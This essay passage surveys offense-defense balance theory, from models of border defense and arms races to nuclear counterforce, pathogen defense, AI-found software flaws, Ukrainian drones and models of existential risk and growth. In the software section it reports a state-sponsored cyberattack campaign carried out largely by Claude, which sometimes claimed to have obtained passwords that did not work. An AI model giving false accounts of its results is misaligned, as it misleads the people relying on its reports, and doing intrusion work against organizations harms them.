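Suppose the defenders spread their soldiers evenly across ten passes, each pass has room for 10,000 attackers, and each defender kills two attackers. With 10,000 soldiers on each side, 1,000 defenders stand in each pass. The attackers all go through one pass, lose 2,000 soldiers and get 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, the attackers can fill two passes and get 6,000 through each. With 50,000 defenders, every pass holds 5,000, enough to destroy the largest force that can fit in it.

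Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation, because attackers gain by massing where the defense is thin. They call the second defensive saturation, because defenders eventually leave no thin places. Together these effects produce "OD-scaling", in which growing investment favors offense first and defense later. The model leaves out reinforcements and treats all points on the border alike, but the same pattern appears when Garfinkel and Dafoe relax its assumptions. It also appears in a much more complicated model of ground war by Stephen Biddle and colleagues.

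So equal cuts in army size do not always make rival states safer. In the example, two countries that each cut their forces from 50,000 to 30,000 would go from complete security to an open border. Cutting further, to 10,000, would help. Two countries with 20,000 soldiers each might be wise to keep arming until both reach 50,000, if they could survive the years in between.

Software can show the same pattern. Suppose a system has 100 undiscovered flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, it can expect 25, but if each finds 90, the expected number falls back to 9. Better automated tools, including AI tools, would act like extra investment by both sides, helping attackers at first and defenders eventually. They would help defenders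 sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

### Where saturation may never come

The pattern depends on whether defenders can cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can in missile defense. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting past both. On average, 4 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 40 get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Enough interceptors to form a solid wall around the ship could in theory stop every missile, but they would probably get in one another's way. Adding missiles on both sides therefore seems to keep favoring the attacker, however many there are.

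It is less clear whether swarms of small drones favor attack or defense. Defending drones could hover near a target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

They leave attacks with pathogens for later work. A defense that stops 99 percent of an invasion is nearly as good as a perfect one, because the few hundred soldiers who slip across the border cannot conquer a country. That is not true of a defense against a virus like the one in Bostrom's example. If attacking with such weapons stays cheap however much people spend on defense, Bostrom's case for global governance is strongest for those weapons, even if borders become easy to hold against armies.

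Garfinkel and Dafoe treat each kind of attack and set of opponents as having its own offense-defense balance. They draw no general conclusion about peace, partly because scholars still dispute whether making attack easier causes wars. Some argue that it can prevent them, for instance because it makes the outcome of a war harder to predict and leaders dislike the risk.

### Why a middling balance can be the worst

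Bressler and colleagues argue that easier attack makes states worse off only up to a point. In their model, states' welfare is highest when defense is very strong, falls as attack becomes easier, and rises again once attack is very strong. Most scholars have assumed that states keep getting worse off as attack becomes easier.

Two identical states first choose how much of their income to spend on arms. After seeing each other's choices, they decide whether to attack. If neither does, they face the same decisions in the next period. If there is a war, the loser disappears for good, and the winner keeps everything and never needs arms again. An attacker with arms *a* defeats a defender with arms *b* with probability

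*ma* / (*ma* + *b*)

where *m* is the offense-defense balance. When *m* is 1, equally armed attackers and defenders have the same chance of winning. When *m* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

For example, let each state have an income of 1 per period. The two share disputed goods worth 0.2, and a victor gains 0.9 a period from the conquered country. War costs the victor 0.05 in every period from then on, and both states value each period half as much as the one before. With these numbers, a simple version of the model gives the following results, where 100 stands for permanent peace without any arms:

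| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Outcome | Income spent on arms | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | Peace | 2% every period | 99 |
| 0.3 | 23% | Peace | 6% every period | 95 |
| 0.6 | 38% | Peace | 27% every period | 75 |
| 1 | 50% | War | 55% once | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | War | 41% once | 77 |
| 10 | 91% | War | 18% once | 87 |

When defense is strong, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, deterrence takes more weapons, and the states end up spending so much on arms that a single war to end the rivalry starts to look attractive. When the ease of attack rises above 0.6, the states can't afford enough arms to deter an attack, and they fight.

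Two states spend the most on a war with each other when attack and defense are evenly matched, because extra arms then do the most to decide who wins. As attack gets stronger than defense, striking first matters more than having the larger army, so both states spend less. Bressler and colleagues use Napoleon's campaigns as an example. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Before invading Russia, where long distances and poor farmland favored the defender, he spent months gathering an army of 685,000, and he then lost most of it.

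A fuller version of the model adds that wars are shorter when attack is strong. Each military operation ends either in victory for one side or in a stalemate, which has a probability of 1/(*m* + 1) and leads to another operation. If each operation costs *k*, the expected cost of the war is *k*(*m* + 1)/*m*. That is 11*k* when *m* is 0.1, 2*k* when it is 1, and 1.1*k* when it is 10. (The paper's simplified formula has this fraction upside down, but its discussion follows the correct version.)

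Surprisingly, a large shift toward attack can leave states better off. In the example, a new weapon that raised *m* from 0.6 to 10 would end the peace but raise average welfare from 75 to 87, because one quick war would replace endless spending on arms. Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in the unification of Japan and of China under the Qin.

This "welfare" belongs to states, and the average doesn't show how it is divided between them. After the war, one state has nearly everything and the other has nothing. In the model, what the victor takes from the conquered country is a gain that offsets much of the loser's loss, even if the conquered people would gladly have paid for arms forever to avoid conquest. Proving that total welfare rises therefore doesn't show that most people would be better off.

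The model also holds the balance fixed, although Bressler and colleagues describe how armies change it during wars. Almost every offensive on the Western Front failed in 1915, but by 1918 tanks and new infantry tactics had made attack much more effective. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, arming can shift the balance too. Two states that spend heavily to deter each other might reach saturation, where deterrence becomes cheap and neither has to fight.

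### Cautions and federation

Bressler and colleagues warn against using their result as an argument for war. Governments often overestimate the strength of attack, and many of the deadliest wars began as plans for a quick victory. Their examples include Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. A government that believes *m* is 10 when it is really 1 will go to war expecting the outcome in the bottom row of the table and get the one with the lowest welfare.

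They also deny that the model supports conquering the world. Oceans and mountain ranges make some regions easy to defend against outside attack, while armies can move freely within them. The model supports unifying each such region, as in Great Britain, but keeping the regions independent of one another. A world organized this way would have fewer states than today's, but still many.

Bressler and colleagues prefer federation to conquest where states can agree to unite, because both end the expense of rivalry but federation needs no war. They cite the *Federalist Papers*, in which Alexander Hamilton and John Jay argued that separate American states would fight one another and keep costly armies, and that people in constant fear of war would give up their liberties for protection. But federations are hard to form, because a weaker state cannot be sure that a stronger one will keep sharing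 power after they unite, and nationalists on both sides may refuse. When federation is impossible, Bressler and colleagues think conquest can be better than a costly and risky peace. They suggest that preserving the Union was reason enough to fight the American Civil War, even apart from ending slavery.

### Wars that nobody can win

All of these results assume that a state can gain from war. If war is destructive enough, a state would prefer peace even to certain victory over an unarmed enemy, which Bressler and colleagues call the Pyrrhic victory condition. In the numerical example, this condition holds once war costs the victor more than 0.55 a period, over half of its original income. Attacking then makes no sense at any value of *m*, and the right-hand side of the U disappears.

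Nuclear weapons may already have created this situation for much of the world. Jervis argued in 1978 that the threat of retaliation had much the same effect as strong defense. Both sides could be secure at once, and deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1 percent of its national output.

In the model, states that meet the condition need no arms, which cannot be right for nuclear weapons. An unarmed country cannot retaliate, so an attacker would suffer little damage and would again gain from conquest. States therefore have to keep enough weapons safe from a first strike to maintain the condition. It would fail in the world Bostrom imagines, where submarines are easy to track, and it might fail if one side built an effective missile defense.

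Even a reliable deterrent can prevent only wars that leaders choose to start. The model leaves out accidental nuclear war, so it could show welfare close to 100 even in a world where an accident was likely to end civilization.

Weapons this destructive also rule out the model's remedy, which is to end anarchy through a decisive war. Such a war might bring tolerable losses if attackers can win quickly and easily. When war would destroy both sides, states have the strongest reason to escape anarchy, but they can do so only by agreement. The finding that decisive wars can improve welfare therefore gives little support to arguments for unification that rest on existential risk.

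### If the winner stops growing

Unification by war looks good in the model partly because nothing goes wrong afterward. Income never grows, with or without unification, so the unified state loses nothing if it stops innovating. It also never spends on arms again, although a real victor might need garrisons. Rebels overthrew the Qin dynasty, for example, about 15 years after it united China.

A modest loss from stagnation could reverse the result. In the example, raising *m* from 0.6 to 10 increased welfare from 75 to 87, but that gain would vanish if the unified state produced about a third less in every period after the war than the model assumes.

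Growth could matter even more than a single loss of income. Suppose two rivals spend 27 percent of their income on arms, as they do when *m* is 0.6, and grow by 1 percent a year, while a unified state of the same total size spends nothing on arms but does not grow. At first, the unified state's people have much more to live on. The rivals catch up after about 32 years, and after a century they have almost twice as much left after paying for their armies. States that value each period half as much as the one before would give little weight to these later gains.

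The example assumes that a unified state would stop growing, which Hanson's argument about rot leaves open. If unification instead freed talent and money for research, the unified state would have the advantage from the first year. The model cannot show which would happen, because rivalry in it produces only arms and war.

Strong defense remains the best outcome either way. It keeps the military burden low without a war, and it leaves several states able to try what the others forbid. But it also removes much of the military pressure that drove improvement in Hoffman's tournament, since a ruler with safe borders can neglect both the army and the economy that pays for it. Safe borders would preserve the chance that one state restarts growth, but they would not force any state to do so.

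## Whether the attack-defense balance can be measured, and where it stands

In the example based on the model by Bressler and colleagues, two states stay at peace when the balance *m* is 0.6 and go to war when it is higher. To act on this result, a government would have to know the real value of *m*. Scholars disagree about how to measure the balance, and some doubt that the concept means much.

### Defining the balance

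Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs a $3 billion army to defeat a $1 billion army, the balance is 3. A higher number means attack is harder, the opposite of ratio-for-success. They assume both sides use their weapons as well as possible, so the number does not depend on which side has better generals.

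The attack-defense balance is also separate from the balance of power. In this example, an attacker with $4 billion would win because it was richer, although defense would still have the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) complains that scholars often confuse the two. They commonly say that tanks favored attack in the 1930s, yet many also think that defense had the advantage in Cold War Europe, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Germany learned to use tanks before its neighbors did, which made Germany stronger but does not show that tanks help attackers once everyone understands them.

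Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defines the balance much more broadly. He counts weapons, geography, the popularity of governments, and also diplomacy, because a state with reliable allies is harder to conquer. He points out that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he treats a period as favoring attack when conquest is easier than usual.

### Two readings of European history

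Van Evera rated the balance in Europe over eight periods and compared it with the amount of war among great powers:

| Period | Military conditions favored | All conditions together favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1815–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
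| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

War correlates loosely with the real attack-defense balance and closely with the perceived one. The big exception to the link with the real balance is 1890–1918, when conquest was hard but leaders thought it was easy. Van Evera also studied ancient China and the United States, and concluded that all three cases support the theory.

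However, he made the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened. Fearon criticized an earlier version of this test for relying almost entirely on diplomacy, such as whether Britain was willing to oppose an aggressor. If defensive diplomacy counts as part of the balance, the theory comes close to claiming that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. This criticism is less damaging to the 1998 ratings, where military conditions alone fit the record about as well as all conditions together. But there are only eight periods, and changing the ratings for two or three could remove the pattern.

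Fearon prefers to infer the balance from how wars unfold. Long wars of attrition between equal opponents suggest that defense is strong, and short, decisive ones suggest that attack is. By this measure, defense was stronger from 1648 to 1789 than in the century after Napoleon. Yet the earlier period had more wars, and they were bloodier on average, which doesn't fit the usual theory that strong defense makes war less likely. Two other facts support that theory. Great powers have not fought major wars with one another in the nuclear age, and neighbors fight far more often than distant states.

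Fearon suggests that an advantage for attackers can discourage war because leaders have more to lose. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border province with little risk to his throne, whereas a ruler who lost to a mass army might see it march into his capital. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers have given easy conquest as a reason for caution.

Fearon's method also has a weakness. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict* that in every war on record, at least one side thought conditions were good enough to fight. If nineteenth-century leaders attacked only when they expected to win quickly, their wars would have been short even if defense was usually strong. Van Evera and Fearon therefore use many of the same peaceful decades as evidence for opposite theories, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which theory is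 right.

### Do weapons decide much?

Keir Lieber, whose work Blagden summarizes, rejects the common rule of thumb that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Attackers need firepower to break through and mobility to exploit the breakthrough, while defenders need mobility to rush troops to the threatened place and firepower to stop the advance. Railroads, tanks and artillery can therefore serve either side.

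Lieber also examined the Prussian wars of 1864–71 and the German decisions for war in 1914 and 1939. He concludes that in each case leaders wanted to improve their country's position and used whatever technology they had. He calls this technological opportunism. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by freeing soldiers to attack elsewhere.

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how armies use their weapons than on the weapons themselves. He compares two offensives whose results were not what the weapons would suggest. In March 1918, German infantry broke through British trenches with few tanks, in a war famous for the strength of its defenses. In July 1944, a British attack near Caen with hundreds of tanks and heavy air support stalled against a deep German defense. If tactics matter this much, nobody can measure the balance from a list of weapons alone. A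 government would also have to predict how well two armies would use them, which is hard even for their own commanders.

Blagden tries to defend the idea of an attack-defense balance by giving it a smaller role. States become hostile for political reasons, but whether they attack depends on what they think an attack could achieve. In 1940 Germany wanted to defeat both France and Britain. Its army conquered France in six weeks, then stopped at the English Channel because it lacked the means to cross against the British navy and air force. Geography and technology made the difference, since neither German intentions nor the quality of the army had changed.

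Blagden doubts that a state can prove its peaceful intentions by buying defensive weapons, since an aggressor could buy the same ones and switch to attack later. On this view, strong defenses can prevent a war without making rivals trust each other. A state that plainly lacks the means to attack is a partial exception. An island without ships or aircraft cannot invade anyone until it builds some, but it also cannot help an ally. If Blagden is right, the safest of Jervis's four worlds, in which peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, may be unattainable even when defense is strong.

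### Two statistical tests

Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer*, tested the theory on great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She separated deterrence from defense, because a state that can punish an attacker may be unable to stop one. She found that the technology of each era was a significant predictor of how often these states attacked and conquered one another. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Offense, Defense, and War*, a review of a collection that includes her article, the theory worked reasonably well for conflicts between great powers but not for conflicts with lesser states.

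Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, studied the international system as a whole. They used statistical models to test whether wars and lesser military disputes were more frequent when attack had the advantage, and whether the attack-defense balance explained conflict better than rival theories did. Their results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, and other explanations proved important.

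The two findings may be compatible. A single worldwide rating assigns the same balance to mountain states, islands and countries on open plains. If the balance depends on local geography, as Blagden argues, such a rating should predict little. Great powers are more alike in their weapons, so a rating based on technology should suit them better.

Adams's result still depends on very few changes in technology, so even thousands of observations over two centuries allow only a handful of real comparisons. The nuclear age is a single era, and it differs from earlier ones in many ways besides its weapons, including the spread of democracy and trade.

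### What leaders believed in 1914

Leaders cannot act on a balance they have not noticed. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued for a larger French standing army because reservists would take three or four weeks to mobilize, and he thought a war would be decided by then. The First World War lasted more than four years. On 22 August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died attacking in the open against machine guns and artillery.

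*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses the First World War to show how hard it is to detect a change in the balance even after it has happened. Machine guns and barbed wire were not secret, but generals learn what a new weapon does partly by fighting with it.

Some historians think the leaders of 1914 were less naive. Blagden notes evidence that some strategists knew the war would be costly and perhaps long but hoped that clever maneuvers would overcome the defenders' advantage. If so, better information about machine guns might not have prevented the war. Leaders can also overestimate defense. In the late 1930s, according to Van Evera, German leaders recognized the power of attack while the other great powers still thought defense had the advantage. Germany's neighbors were therefore less prepared than they should have been.

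A world government would avoid such misjudgments between states, though its generals could still misjudge their chances against a rebellion.

### Nuclear weapons

Van Evera thinks nuclear weapons gave defense an overwhelming advantage, even though no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. As Jervis argued, the threat of retaliation can take the place of defense. Fearon adds that this depends on where a state keeps its weapons, since bombers crowded onto exposed airfields would tempt an enemy to strike first.

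Lieber and Daryl Press argued in a 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce," that technology is making retaliation less certain. States protect their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. More accurate missiles make hardening less effective. By Lieber and Press's estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 80 percent by 2017. Better satellites, drones and underwater sensors also make hidden weapons, such as mobile missiles and submarines, easier to find.

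But an attacker needs to destroy nearly everything. If each warhead independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads would destroy it 96 percent of the time. About 4 out of 100 silos would survive, with enough missiles to ruin several cities. With three warheads per silo, the attacker would still have only a 45 percent chance of destroying all 100, even if it knew where every one was.

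Critics also reply that states can get better at hiding their weapons as rivals get better at finding them. They can build decoys and tunnels, jam sensors and move their launchers more often. No leader could fully test a disarming strike in advance, and a failed one could bring catastrophic nuclear retaliation. These are strong reasons to think the large American and Russian arsenals are secure for now, but they are less reassuring for a country with a few dozen weapons.

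Sensors could also cause trouble without making a first strike possible. A government that suspects its missiles are vulnerable may build more or prepare to launch on warning, which makes false alarms more dangerous. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024. Fear of a disarming strike is one plausible reason among several for this growth.

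### Engineered pathogens

The threat of retaliation does little to deter a lone attacker who does not care about surviving, or one whom nobody can identify. Tabarrok's readers also pointed out that an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine to the whole world.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how long it can take to develop and distribute a defense. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in several countries authorized the first fully tested vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast by earlier standards, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

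Earlier detection would help because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a warning that comes 30 days sooner arrives when there are 1/64 as many cases. Routine genetic testing of wastewater and travelers might provide such a warning before doctors notice anything unusual. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, so governments can prepare them before an outbreak, while a vaccine usually can't be developed until the pathogen is identified.

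Defenders also do not have to protect everyone perfectly. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions block more than two-thirds of transmissions. If each would infect ten others, precautions must block more than 90 percent. Attackers still have an advantage, but defenders can overcome it by combining measures that each work moderately well. This is hardest in the first few weeks, when people don't yet know they need protection. A pathogen designed to evade one defense might also evade several.

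Almost no evidence exists for measuring this balance. No one has released a contagious engineered pathogen in a large attack, and natural pandemics don't involve an opponent who adapts. Biological attacks have been rare, which may mean that such weapons are hard to make or only that few people have tried.

### Flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools for finding software flaws to help attackers at first and defenders later. They cite security expert Bruce Schneier's view that defenders may eventually find and fix all the flaws in a piece of software before anyone can exploit them.

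In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software in which the organizers had planted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 of these and repaired 43, and they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The results show that machines can repair software, not only attack it, but the contest did not pit defenders against attackers trying to break in.

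That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude AI to attack about thirty organizations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

In early 2026, AI still seemed much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers could then fix. In several hundred attempts, it turned the flaws into working attacks only twice. A month later, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks in a similar test, which left out some of the browser's other protections. It also reported that more than 99 percent of the flaws the new model had found in various programs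 were still unrepaired. These are a company's accounts of its own products, but they suggest that any defensive lead can disappear quickly.

Repairs are the main bottleneck. Software companies have to check each reported flaw, write a fix that does not break anything else, and persuade users to install it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft released a fix. Large technology companies may therefore approach the saturation that Schneier expects while hospitals, factories and small governments remain exposed. For now, the evidence fits an early advantage for attackers better than a settled advantage for defenders.

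### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones have made it harder for large forces to advance in Ukraine. They watch the front constantly, so troops and vehicles that gather for an attack quickly come under fire. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, reported that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, even though 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

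Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated in June 2025 that Russian forces near Kharkiv had advanced an average of about 50 meters a day, compared with about 80 for British and French troops at the Somme in 1916. Drones slowed the Russian advance, but so did mines, artillery and poor Russian tactics. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops quickly captured hundreds of square kilometers of Russia's Kursk region, where the border was thinly defended. The same weapons therefore allowed both stalemate and breakthrough, as Biddle's argument would predict.

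Drones that help defenders hold ground can also help attackers strike far behind the front. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers parked at distant air bases. Some of the aircraft were types that can carry nuclear weapons, like the exposed bombers in Fearon's example. Russia could still retaliate because its missile submarines and silos were unharmed, but a country that relied on a few aircraft would have reason to worry about a similar attack.

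Both armies keep changing their jamming, control systems and tactics, sometimes within months. Conclusions from 2025 may not apply to the next war, especially if drones begin to operate in large coordinated swarms.

### Where division looks most dangerous

Political fragmentation seems most dangerous when the threat is engineered pathogens, because one country's failure to control them can endanger all the others and the threat of retaliation offers little protection. If each of 200 states had a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a release in a given year, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least one failed. A world authority would improve these odds only if it policed laboratories better than the states did.

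Nuclear weapons rank second. Secure retaliation makes deliberate attack unattractive, but states keep thousands of warheads ready because they are rivals. A change in sensors or a false alarm could therefore lead to catastrophe, whereas the drones used in Ukraine mostly slow conquest. Cyberattacks are harder to rank because they seem unlikely to destroy civilization alone but could do so indirectly by interfering with nuclear warning systems.

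This ranking deserves only moderate confidence. The case for putting pathogens first rests on how contagion works and how slowly vaccines are delivered, not on a record of attacks. A cheap and widely used defense could reverse the ranking. Nobody can estimate any of these balances well enough to say how many lives unification would save.

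## Whether a world that stops growing is any safer

Permanent stagnation would not guarantee survival. A civilization that stopped inventing would never draw another ball from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, but it would have to live with every dangerous technology it already had for as long as the stagnation lasted.

### Having a dangerous technology and inventing one

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that a pause in development stops transition risk while the pause lasts, but state risk continues. Transition risk is the danger that comes with each new invention. The first atomic test in 1945 carried this risk because the physicists could have been wrong when they calculated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. State risk is the danger per year of living at a given level of technology. The nuclear arsenals built after the test carry this risk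 because every year brings another chance of war or a false alarm.

A world that stops growing will almost certainly go extinct eventually if it stops at a level of technology that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1 percent, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is about 63 percent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction in his 2007 review of climate change, but nobody has measured the true rate. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of extinction would take 10,000 years to reach 63 percent instead of 1,000, so a lower constant rate would only delay extinction.

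Growth might resume before humanity goes extinct, but the more durable the stagnation, the more likely extinction is to come first. If growth has a yearly chance *r* of resuming and extinction has a yearly chance *h*, extinction comes first with probability *h*/(*h* + *r*). With *h* at 0.1 percent, that probability is about 17 percent if *r* is 0.5 percent, and 91 percent if *r* is 0.01 percent.

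Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

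Freezing one technology also leaves everything around it free to change. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power, which led to more coal burning because demand for electricity kept growing. Similarly, a world without new inventions would keep using up its fuels, and bacteria would keep evolving resistance to its antibiotics.

A stagnant world could still lower its yearly risk by dismantling warheads or closing laboratories, and a world authority might do this more easily than rival states, but people would almost certainly still know how to rebuild them.

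### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier paper with the same title, divides the economy into consumption and safety. Safety includes everything from laboratory protection to locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The hazard rate is

hazard = *k* · *C*^*ε* · *H*^(−*β*)

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety and *k* is a constant. The exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and how strongly safety lowers it. If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by 41 percent. To keep the danger constant while consumption doubles, a society needs four times as much safety.

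When *β* is larger than *ε*, growth reduces the danger even if the share of resources going to safety never changes. When *ε* is somewhat larger, the danger falls only if society moves resources from consumption to safety. When *ε* is much larger, Aschenbrenner finds that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

Even people with no concern for future generations have a reason to move resources to safety as they get richer, because each extra bit of consumption adds less to their lives. Suppose well-being is 2(1 − 1/√*C*), where *C* is now one person's consumption and a life with *C* = 1 is barely worth living. Someone with *C* = 9 has a well-being of 1.33. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 2, so this person should refuse any gamble for infinite wealth that carries more than a 33 percent risk of death. At *C* = 100 the limit is 10 percent, and at *C* = 10,000 it is 1 percent.

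Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler formula:

hazard = *k* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the most that people could consume with current technology, and *x* is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky ways of making things. In the paper's simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, so doubling technology doubles the danger if *x* stays the same. If people instead keep their consumption constant, *x* halves and the danger falls by half.

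Each year a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, weighing consumption now against the value of the future. At first people are poor and the danger is small, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. It is an economic reason to think that humanity may be living through a temporary "time of perils".

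The simulation starts in 1949. In it, the hazard rate, or the yearly risk that humanity destroys itself, is about 0.1 percent today and peaks about 25 years from now. It eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year. Technology grows by 2 percent a year throughout, but consumption growth eventually slows to 0.8 percent because safety takes an ever larger share. Counting from today, the simulation gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. It also has no safety effort before the peak, which is unrealistic, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this results from the formula they chose.

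### When faster growth lowers the total risk

The total risk is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years. If this sum is *X*, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2 percent risk per year. Spending ten years there adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and five years adds about 1. Faster growth shortens this stage and so lowers the total risk, even if it makes the danger rise sooner.

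The prospect of growth also gives people a reason to accept stricter safety rules now, because they would have more to lose in a richer future. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

These results hold only if the sum of the hazard rate over all future years is finite, which a falling hazard rate does not guarantee. In a borderline case, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the hazard rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is elapsed time. That sum is infinite, so a catastrophe is certain. If extra consumption loses its value more slowly than that, the hazard rate settles at a level above zero, and a catastrophe is again certain. Faster growth then cannot change whether the catastrophe happens, but it can make it happen sooner.

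A world can also grow too slowly to survive. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of elapsed time for the world to have any chance of lasting. A world that added the same amount of technology every year would never stagnate, but it would be certain to destroy itself eventually.

The model also assumes that *β* exceeds *α*, meaning that safety efforts are more powerful than technology is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption partly by pointing out that without it, civilization is doomed unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth makes no difference. That is a reason to act as if the assumption were true, but not evidence for it. The assumption would fail in a world with what Bostrom calls "easy nukes".

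The argument also holds only if everything speeds up together. Speeding up vaccine research alone would be better than speeding up both vaccine research and virus engineering, and speeding up virus engineering alone would be worse than either.

A comment on *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that stopping might be better than growing if risk is low today but would peak very high with further growth. Suppose today's risk were 0.001 percent a year, and continued growth carried a 50 percent chance of catastrophe before the world became safe. A stagnant world would take about 69,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Anyone concerned with the next few thousand years should then prefer to stop, while a longtermist thinking about millions of years should still prefer growth, unless waiting could make that growth safer.

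### When the danger comes from experiments

Transition risk changes the argument, because carrying out the same dangerous experiments sooner does not reduce their total risk. Suppose reaching a safe level of technology takes 100 such experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the world. The total risk is 9.5 percent whether people carry them out over a century or a decade.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of technological development raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). When *ζ* is 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk, as in the example. When *ζ* is less than 1, faster development lowers total risk. When *ζ* is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, perhaps because inspectors are overworked or nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If *ζ* is 2, doing two experiments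 a year instead of one quadruples the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total risk of the 100 experiments rises from 9.5 percent to about 18 percent.

When all of the danger is transition risk, permanent stagnation is the safest course, even in cases where slowing down does not reduce the danger. People avoid the risk entirely by never carrying out the advanced experiments.

The real world has both kinds of risk. In the example with *ζ* at 2, suppose the world also faces a state risk of 0.4 percent a year until it has completed all 100 experiments, and is safe afterward:

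| Experiments per year | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 39% |

The best speed is two a year. Going too fast or too slowly costs lives, but only stopping makes the catastrophe certain. 2PM's *Strategy* quotes the general result from the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025): when risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to that version's abstract, the safest rate "may easily be high". How high depends on *ζ*, which nobody has measured.

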